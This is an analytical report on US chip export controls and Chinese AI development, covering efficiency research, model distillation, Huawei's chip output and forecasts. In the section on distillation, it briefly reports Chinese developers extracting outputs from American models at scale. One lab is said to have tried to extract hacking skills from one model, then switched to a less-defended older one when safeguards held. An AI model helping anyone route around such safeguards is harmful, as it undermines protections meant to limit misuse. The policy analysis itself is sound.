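Companies that only run models are much less exposed. Tencent doesn't expect the rule to hurt its cloud revenue much, because that business mostly runs models and can use a small number of domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Companies that build products on other developers' models are even less exposed. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, told AFP that the effect on them had been minimal. He said in The Straits Times that very few of them train their own models, and that those that do don't need very powerful chips.

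## Can efficient methods and distillation make up for missing chips?

Efficient methods and distillation have probably made up for part of the compute that Chinese developers lack. The evidence suggests that they reduce the compute needed severalfold, but the best-supplied American developers have at least ten times as much compute as many of their Chinese rivals. Distillation also depends on access to American models, and American companies are trying to restrict that access.

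### The argument that scarcity defeats the controls

Export controls rest on the assumption that whoever lacks the best chips will fall behind in AI. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that this assumption is outdated. During the Cold War, computing power depended almost entirely on hardware, so restricting hardware worked. Today developers can also improve a model with better algorithms and designs, and with cheaper ways of running it. The paper's example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. The paper attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data (training text that models generate) rather than the most advanced chips. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese compute but predicts that developers will work around any single restriction.

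Each new restriction could even backfire by speeding up research that makes chips matter less. A developer with plenty of chips can often solve a problem by using more of them, but one with few has to find more efficient methods and may also take more risks. Epoch AI points out that a failed risk costs more when training runs are many times larger, so leading developers may prefer methods they already trust.

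There is some evidence that chip scarcity has changed what Chinese researchers work on. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that American developers also pursue efficiency, but that it is much more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity". Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them with little compute. Around major US policy events, Chinese developers also started to copy open language-model code much more often for their own work, while the rate among American developers barely changed.

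This pattern doesn't prove that the controls caused the shift. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 controls and drew researchers everywhere towards language models. Chinese companies also had less money than American ones, so they had a reason to economise even without the controls. Most of the methods that Jin and colleagues tracked make models cheaper to run or adapt, so they help more with serving users than with training a flagship model.

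For efficiency to overcome the controls, Chinese developers would also need better methods than the American leaders. If both sides double their efficiency, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold. Epoch AI considered three ways a developer short of compute might gain more than its rivals: inventing better methods, rebuilding the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

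### How much less compute DeepSeek used

The best-known example of Chinese efficiency is DeepSeek's R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips to train V3, the model R1 is built on. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need about eight weeks to do R1's training and 19 months to do o1's.

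The tenfold difference is very uncertain. Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for o1 speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for the later training. Ordinary progress also explains part of the difference. GPT-4o came out seven months before V3, and if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it would have improved about 1.9 times in that period. That leaves a factor of about five for DeepSeek's own advantage. If o1 took half as much compute as estimated, the remaining factor is less than three.

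DeepSeek may not have achieved all of the remainder by itself either. It already knew from o1 that training a model to reason at length worked. After R1 came out, OpenAI also accused it of distilling American models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). The estimates also cover only training runs, not the experiments before them.

### Inventing better methods

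If researchers could develop better methods with very few chips, the controls would do little to stop Chinese developers from doing the same. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much computing power past innovations had required. He went through the technical reports for Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers had used. For each one, he read the original paper and added up the operations for every model the researchers trained, including those used only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of their chips.

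The two measures can differ widely, as these examples show:

| Innovation | Purpose | Operations used | Hardware speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Faster processing of long texts | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Dividing a large model among many chips | Negligible | 50 |

A quarter of the 36 innovations took almost no computing operations to develop. Many of these performed the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model. Researchers still needed enough hardware to test the innovations at scale.

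Barnett then found that limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have blocked about half of the innovations. Limiting each project to the speed of eight H100s would also have blocked about half. He concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough hardware for the research. China has the equivalent of millions of H100s, so the controls are far looser than the limits he tested.

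But the hardware needs are growing. The number of operations used to develop a typical innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold. If this continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. That exceeds the roughly 760 that a Chinese company can rent in one data centre without a licence under the November 2026 rule, though the larger Chinese developers have clusters of that size at home.

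Barnett's conclusion that new methods take little compute to develop is hard to reconcile with how AI companies use their compute. Most of it goes to experiments, even at companies as short of chips as MiniMax. Failed ideas are one possible explanation, since he counted only the experiments that researchers published. But failed experiments as small as the published ones can't explain much of the total, because training R1 took more than 6,000 times as many operations as FlashAttention's experiments.

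Large tests are a more likely explanation, since the benefits of some methods appear only at scale. Barnett acknowledges that his count often misses these later tests. It also excludes post-training and the private research of closed developers. Chinese researchers may therefore have plenty of good ideas but, with too few chips, take longer to find out which ones to use in their next flagship model.

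Epoch AI thinks developers with a lot of compute will probably out-invent those with little. It notes that Google and OpenAI, which both had plenty of compute, developed the Transformer, scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute) and reasoning models. Yet Google's researchers trained their Transformers on a single machine with eight chips, using about a hundred-thousandth of R1's compute. Their advantage was probably talent and money rather than chips. American companies still pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

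Even if Barnett is right, Chinese developers would only invent methods as fast as before. With equal methods and a tenth of the compute, they would still be at least 10 months behind, according to the lag formula.

### Rebuilding the leaders' methods

A follower can avoid much of the research by working out what the leaders did. Just knowing that something is possible often makes it much easier to achieve. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months, a small academic team used the few public details to build a similar system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold used about half the compute but scored 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2.

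Developers reproduced reasoning models just as quickly. Several had their own within months of o1, sometimes using several times less training compute. Epoch AI had heard second-hand that Anthropic had one within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, fast replication isn't limited to developers with few chips.

Rebuilding a leader's methods can't by itself offset a shortage of chips, because the follower still has fewer chips to run them on. It can only remove the extra lag from learning about new methods late. Leaders can also copy followers.

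### Distilling the leaders' models

Distillation can do more, because the follower benefits from the compute that went into the leader's model. In the original method, a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. An outside company usually sees only the teacher's answers, so it trains its student on many of those. In both cases, the follower gets worked examples it would otherwise have to find by trial and error or buy from human experts.

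DeepSeek showed how well this works by distilling its own R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. It used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). Epoch AI collected the results. AIME and MATH are tests of competition mathematics, and GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
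|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter model keeps most of R1's ability on these tests, but the smallest model loses a lot. Its odds of solving a problem are about a tenth of R1's on AIME and about a seventh on MATH. Its score is much closer to R1's on MATH than on AIME, mostly because MATH is easier and R1 was already near the maximum. Its GPQA score is not far above the 25% it would get by guessing.

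The compute savings also depend heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that the distilled models used several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models would need for the same GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less for the same MATH scores. Competition mathematics is a narrow skill that a few billion tokens of worked solutions can teach. Science questions also require knowledge, which a small model has less room to store.

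A developer trying to catch up with the frontier needs the broader kind of ability, and there is less evidence about how much distillation helps with that. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. But the mini models do much worse on some other benchmarks, especially those that test knowledge. Based on cases like these, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold.

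A student model also can't copy a model that its developer keeps private, and imitation alone won't take the student past its teacher. Distillation doesn't replace reinforcement learning either. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that developers need reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task, so even a developer that distils needs plenty of chips.

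### How much efficiency the lag implies

The lag itself gives a rough check on these savings. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the simple lag formula gives the efficiency advantage that a Chinese developer would need in order to trail by only a certain number of months:

| Lag | Advantage needed with a tenfold gap in compute | With a twentyfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.1 times | 8.1 times |
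| 6 months | 2.6 times | 5.2 times |
| 8 months | 1.6 times | 3.3 times |
| 10 months | None (about 1.0) | 2.1 times |

With a tenfold gap in compute, Chinese labs would need an advantage of 1.6 to 4 times to be only four to eight months behind, as is usually estimated. Distillation could provide that without any better methods. With a twentyfold gap, distillation might not be enough for the shorter lags.

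The efficiency advantage may be smaller than public scores suggest. If the 8-to-10-month lag that Håvard Ihle found on private tests is more accurate and the gap is tenfold, there is little advantage to explain. Distillation may be one reason the lag looks shorter on public tests, since Epoch AI warns that distilled models are more likely to do well on particular benchmarks without being as good in general.

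### The accusations against Chinese developers

American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models on a huge scale without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, the company told US senators that Alibaba alone accounted for 28.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). By September the count had reached nearly 200 million. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named Alibaba as the largest user, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) relayed the figure for Z.ai:

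| Developer | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June to July |

If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert has suggested for an earlier campaign, they would total about 1.5 trillion tokens. Not all of these tokens became training data. Anthropic reported that Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its own training systems, and some of the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and DeepSeek were used to answer their customers' requests. But if even 1% of Alibaba's exchanges were useful for training, it would have had nearly four times as many tokens as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

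The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the models improved. Anthropic says that distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges in its own research, but it gave no measurements. The company also has an interest in the dispute as a competitor and a consistent supporter of export restrictions.

OpenAI has made a similar accusation against people associated with Moonshot, according to The Business Times. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory. The agencies dated the activity to "at least late 2024", just before R1 came out, and claimed that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

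China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory as baseless. It called distillation a common, neutral technique and accused Washington of a double standard, because American developers had disclosed that they distil Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic itself calls it legitimate when a developer has permission. The dispute is about permission and whether the campaigns took place as described.

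Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of Kimi K3. In July, before Anthropic's September report, it told China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both accounts could be true, because a new architecture can get more out of each chip while distilled examples improve the post-training. Chan thinks both matter. He told the committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the papers Chinese developers publish.

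### Why safeguards complicate the credit for chip controls

American companies are making distillation harder, and this seems to be affecting Chinese developers. The safeguards that reportedly helped to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 have also slowed Moonshot, an unnamed person told Reuters. Moonshot has since begun distilling models from Google and Meta, according to The Business Times. Similarly, Z.ai first tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable but found it too well defended and turned to the older Opus 4.6, Infobae reported.

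Safeguards at one company therefore mainly lower the quality of the models available to distill from, rather than stop distillation. They would work better if all the leading developers had them, and keeping a model private works better still. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. If more developers hold back their best models, Chinese developers will have to learn from older ones.

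This makes it harder to tell how well the chip controls work. If distillation has been making up for missing chips, the short lag of recent years understates how much the controls set Chinese developers back. The lag could then grow in 2027 even if Washington licensed every rented chip, because safeguards could limit distillation. If distillation now saves Chinese developers a factor of three in compute, losing it completely would add about 5 months under the lag formula, compared with 3 months from losing half their chips. Attributing the whole increase to the November rule on rented chips would then overstate that rule's effect.

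The two measures also affect each other. A developer that can't distil needs more compute to create its own training examples, so the safeguards make a chip shortage worse. Losing rented chips also gives a developer more reason to distil. The combined effect could be larger than either alone, and there would be no single correct way to divide it between the two measures.

Comparing Chinese companies could still help to separate the effects of the chip rule from those of better safeguards. Anthropic accuses both DeepSeek and Moonshot of distillation, so better safeguards should affect both. But Moonshot seems to depend far more than DeepSeek on chips rented abroad. If Moonshot's models fell behind DeepSeek's in 2027, that would suggest the chip rule mattered. If both fell equally far behind the American leaders, the safeguards would be a more likely cause. With only two companies, though,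 a single good idea at either one could outweigh both effects, so the comparison could easily mislead.

In April, Chatham House recommended combining chip controls with checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud and limits on what users can ask of them. Washington and the American companies have moved towards this approach. The November rule covers part of the cloud checks, and the companies' safeguards against distillation are a private version of the limits on use. If this combination slows Chinese developers, it will support the view that chip controls alone were not enough, but it will also show that better methods can't always make up for a shortage of chips.

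## Can Chinese-made chips fill the gap, and when?

By about 2028, Chinese-made chips could replace much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but they are unlikely to match American supply this decade. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main obstacles are memory and manufacturing, and US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking tools make both worse.

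### Where production is tight

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with stacks of memory. Huawei and T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, design these chips but depend on other companies to make the parts. SMIC, a state-backed manufacturer, makes logic dies for Huawei. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, supplies memory, and packaging companies join the dies and memory together.

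SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These need several passes to print the finest patterns, which slows production and raises costs. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, will fit about 224 million per square millimetre in Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

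Many Chinese dies also have defects. Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, cited estimates that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips come out usable, compared with perhaps 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Large dies suffer most. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per unit of area, the share of dies of area A that have none is:

Y = e^(−DA)

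Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of only 12%. The low yield of large dies probably explains why Huawei shrank its logic dies from about 665 mm² in its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, to about 400 mm² in the 2026 Ascend 950. At the phone chip's defect density, the smaller die would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

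Analysts disagree about whether SMIC still limits output. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that it soon would not, because SMIC would have advanced capacity for 45,000 wafers a month by the end of the year and Huawei needed at most 20,000. According to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI sau 4 năm*, Morgan Stanley put China's advanced capacity at only about 8,000 wafers a month in 2025, rising to 20,000 in 2027 and 42,000 in 2028. If Morgan Stanley is right, logic dies could stay scarce through 2027.

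Memory is the tighter limit in most accounts. CXMT has begun to produce HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only about a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. Chinese companies stockpiled roughly 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production this year shows how little depends on Chinese HBM. The last column applies Epoch AI's conversion method to each chip:

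| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

The split is uncertain, especially for smuggled memory, but Huawei's reliance on foreign parts is well documented. In every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip as of October 2025, the logic dies came from TSMC and the memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, according to Adamson and colleagues. Huawei is now moving away from TSMC's dies, and SMIC makes its 950PR chip, Tom's Hardware reported.

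Training also needs software that divides the work among thousands of chips and keeps them busy. Nvidia has been improving its software, CUDA, for many years with help from leading AI developers. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek couldn't complete its R2 training run on Ascends, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek and Huawei have since adapted TileLang, a programming tool that also supports Nvidia's chips, to a system of 128 Ascend 950s. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) notes that this makes switching from Nvidia easier but has not displaced CUDA.

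### Performance per chip

The Ascend 950 does 8-bit calculations at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Huawei plans to double its chips' speed with each of the next two generations, but Nvidia's are improving too. This table uses 4-bit speeds, in quadrillions of operations a second, from the two companies' published plans and Epoch AI's estimates:

| Date | Huawei's best chip | Nvidia's best chip | Nvidia's lead |
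|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950: 2 | B300: 13.5 | 6.8 times |
| Most of 2027 | Ascend 950: 2 | Rubin: 35 | 17.5 times |
| End of 2027 | Ascend 960: 4 | Rubin: 35 | 8.8 times |
| End of 2028 | Ascend 970: 8 | Rubin Ultra: 38 | 4.8 times |

The size of Nvidia's lead over Huawei depends on release dates, and Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, would widen it again. Measured in time, Huawei stays about four years behind. Its Ascend 970, also due in 2028, should come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

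These figures exaggerate the gap for some work. The B300's lead over the Ascend 950 is only about 4.5 times at 8-bit precision. The 950DT moves data to and from memory half as fast as the B300, and Epoch AI assumes it costs half as much, so the two may serve users equally well per dollar. For training, the published figures probably overstate Huawei's performance. The 910C has about 80% of the H100's processing power on paper, but DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60% as well, according to McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

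### Total output

Adamson and colleagues projected in October 2025 that Huawei would make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million they projected for American companies. They count a B300 as about 3.8 H100s, so Huawei's range equals roughly 235,000 to 610,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's newer figure of 880,000 is well above that range, mostly because of the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs. Without the 950PRs, Huawei's total would be about 500,000, within the earlier range. Huawei got around the HBM shortage by giving these chips slower memory. They are for prefill (processing prompts) and are less useful for work that needs fast memory.

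Nvidia will make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 26 times as many as Huawei. The gap would be nearly 200 times if Huawei used only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI breaks this down into the amount of usable HBM each company gets and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte: 73 × 2.7 = about 200.
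- In 2028, it has 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte: 11 × 9 = about 100.

China's memory shortage should therefore ease considerably by 2028, but by then Huawei's weaker chips will be the bigger problem. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

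### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72 much faster chips. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei plans to ship in late 2026, connects 8,192 Ascend 950s. On paper, its chips match about 1,200 Nvidia B300s, or 17 of Nvidia's 72-chip systems.

The larger systems use more electricity. The CloudMatrix does 40% as much work per watt as Nvidia's best Blackwell servers, according to Adamson and colleagues, so a job that needs 100 megawatts on Nvidia's chips would need about 250 on Huawei's. China can supply the extra power more easily than most countries because it has far more generating capacity than the United States.

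Reliability may be a harder problem. In pretraining, a single failure can force engineers to restart from the last saved copy of the model. Even if each Ascend were as reliable as a B300, a system with seven times as many chips would have seven times as many chip failures. The extra switches and optical cables can fail too.

Communication between chips also gets harder as systems grow. The 72 chips in Nvidia's system can all exchange data at full speed. Huawei's SuperPoD has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in total, so data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. Software can keep most of the traffic local for some jobs. For example, many large models consist of separate "experts", only a few of which handle each word, and engineers can spread these experts over many chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders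 need to judge how well the whole system works.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba test Chinese chips

Chinese companies have already used domestic chips for part of the training process. In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This was an advance, but it did not include pretraining. Feng (2026) noted in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers do well at serving models but still struggle with training.

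DeepSeek is now attempting much more with V5, its next flagship. It plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the core training hardware and begin full training in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). But Hindustan Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that DeepSeek has already been training V5 on Ascends, according to people familiar with the matter. That work may consist of small trial runs. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites unnamed industry sources for the plan, and DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it.

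Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts on 19 November that the company was already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips, according to IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026). He didn't say how much of the training those chips would do. T-Head applied in September to list its shares in Hong Kong, so Alibaba has a reason to promote the chips. In March, Wu conceded that they still lagged behind foreign chips, according to TweakTown's *Alibaba admits the nearly 500,000 chips it made are weaker than NVIDIA's*. T-Head's next chip, the V900, should be three times as fast as its current one and enter mass production in early 2027.

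If DeepSeek pretrains V5 mainly on Ascends and the model is close to the frontier, that would show that Huawei's hardware and software can sustain a large training run. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be a critical year for learning whether Chinese systems can do this reliably over long periods. A successful V5 run would also bring Huawei more customers, whose engineers would find and help fix faults in CANN.

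But a successful V5 wouldn't show that China has enough chips. On paper, about 4,100 Ascend 950s would match the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. Even a run ten times that size would use only an eighth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Developers also need chips for experiments and serving users, and one good model wouldn't show how many Nvidia chips DeepSeek had used for its experiments. A strong result could also come partly from better methods or distillation. Kyle Chan told VOA that the real benchmark will be the performance of models trained entirely on Chinese chips.

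A failure also wouldn't prove that Ascends can never train a flagship model, because it might come from immature software that Huawei could fix within a year.

### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, argue that the controls help Nvidia's Chinese rivals. If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia chips, they have to buy domestic ones, which gives Huawei money for research and gives developers a reason to learn its software. Those who switch might not return to Nvidia even if Washington lifted the controls. The newsletter Geopolitechs describes a future in which Chinese developers are locked into domestic software platforms.

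Chinese companies appear to be switching to domestic chips. In June 2026, Chinese technology executives told Bloomberg Intelligence that they would spend 46% of their AI chip budgets on locally made chips over the next year, up from 30%, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*. Tencent executives expect the November rule to push more companies towards domestic suppliers. The controls on tools may similarly send more business to Chinese toolmakers. Their work is increasingly driven by US–Chinese competition in AI, according to American Affairs, a policy journal.

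The main reply is that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) pointed out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable American controls. Beijing also takes its own steps to protect its chipmakers. It has kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved, and its planned 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) data centre programme would buy at least 80% of its technology from local suppliers. Still, Beijing might be less determined to replace Nvidia if Washington had never cut off supplies, and Feith's examples also suggest that China can succeed when it tries.

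The disagreement depends largely on whether Chinese output is limited by demand, which the controls increase, or by supply. Huawei already sells more or less everything it can make, and the 950PR's price reportedly rose about 20% as orders grew. In the short term, extra demand raises Huawei's revenue more than its output, because it can't quickly get more memory or better chipmaking tools. Over a decade, the revenue could matter much more if it paid for those tools.

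This makes the controls on tools central to the argument, because they reduce the supply of Chinese-made chips while the chip controls increase demand for them. China makes only 20% to 30% of its own chipmaking equipment, and a smaller share of the equipment for advanced chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *分析：大陸算力國產化 H200晶片放行不影響趨勢*. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese EUV machines will be available before 2030. But the controls have gaps. Adamson and colleagues found that most Chinese buyers could still get some DUV machines capable of making 7-nanometre chips, and Feith criticised Dutch and Japanese companies for continuing to sell tools and servicing to China.

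To get around the lithography limit, Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, using bonding machines that the controls mostly don't cover. Its first stacked AI chip is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia expects to ship one that combines stacking with denser dies.

### A large share of a small total

The Swiss bank UBS forecasts that Chinese companies will supply 83% of China's AI chips in 2027 and 88% in 2028, up from about 40% in 2025. McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia, and that its output relative to Nvidia's will fall from about 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions. These forecasts can both be right because UBS measures a share of Chinese purchases, while McGuire compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide output.

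Chinese chipmakers' share of the domestic market can rise without them making more chips, if imports fall. China bought about 4 million AI chips in 2025, including 2.36 million from Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Chinese companies therefore supplied 1.64 million, or 41%. If imports had been only 220,000, the same 1.64 million chips would have been 88% of the market, but China would have had less than half as many chips in total.

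UBS expects output to grow to 3.7 million chips in 2027 and 5.5 million in 2028, but still expects supply to fall 20% to 30% short of demand, according to 聯合新聞網's *瑞銀：陸AI晶片規模將暴衝 本土廠商明年市占率超過八成*. Huawei's planned Ascend 960 roughly equals an H100 at 8-bit precision. Even if all 5.5 million chips in 2028 were that fast, they would equal about 6% of the nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia that year.

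If Chinese chips in 2027 are as fast on average as Huawei's in 2026, UBS's 3.7 million would add about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. That could still be enough to replace the roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. But many of the new chips might not suit training, and developers would need some of them for growth they had already planned.

Epoch AI is much less optimistic. It estimates that Huawei could produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using Chinese HBM alone. UBS counts other chipmakers too, but its forecast still seems to require faster progress at CXMT, continued smuggling or more chips with slower memory. In an optimistic Epoch AI scenario for 2030, China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to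 make in 2028.

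## What have forecasters predicted, and how have they fared?

Forecasts that Chinese models would stay a few months behind American ones have so far held up better than forecasts that they would take the lead or fall far behind. But most of the forecasts still have months or years to run, and several don't specify how to judge whether they were right.

### Two readings of DeepSeek's R1

The best-known forecast came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that DeepSeek's low costs did not weaken the case for the controls. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and he counted another factor of two because DeepSeek-V3 was weaker than the leading American models. He would therefore have expected V3 to cost about an eighth as much as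 American models developed a year earlier, and he judged that DeepSeek had done no better than that. He also expected companies to spend any savings on training better models, so they would want more chips.

Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have that many chips. If China got millions too, both countries would have such AI; otherwise the United States and its allies would have it alone, at least for a while, and could use it to build even better AI and extend their lead.

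It is not yet known whether such AI will arrive by the end of 2027, and the condition about chips is ambiguous. Chinese companies have perhaps four to six million H100-equivalents, counting smuggled and rented chips. If the condition means millions of chips in a single project, China doesn't appear to have met it.

Some of Amodei's supporting claims are easier to check. He guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and expected the gap to grow greatly. The best-supplied American developers now have at least ten times as much compute as many Chinese rivals. But he thought that several companies could make good reasoning models only while the method was new and cheap. Almost two years later, several Chinese developers still release reasoning models that are only months behind. He also doubted that smugglers could hide even $10 billion of trade.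 Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, which would be worth more than $16 billion at $25,000 each.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite lesson in the same month, arguing that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use compute more efficiently. Chinese models' lag has since grown from about two months for R1 to between five and eight months for the best models of 2026, measured against the frontier's trend line on the ECI. If faster progress were the controls' main effect, the lag should have kept shrinking. The controls could still have encouraged efficiency, but not by enough to close the gap.

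### A forecast based on shares of compute

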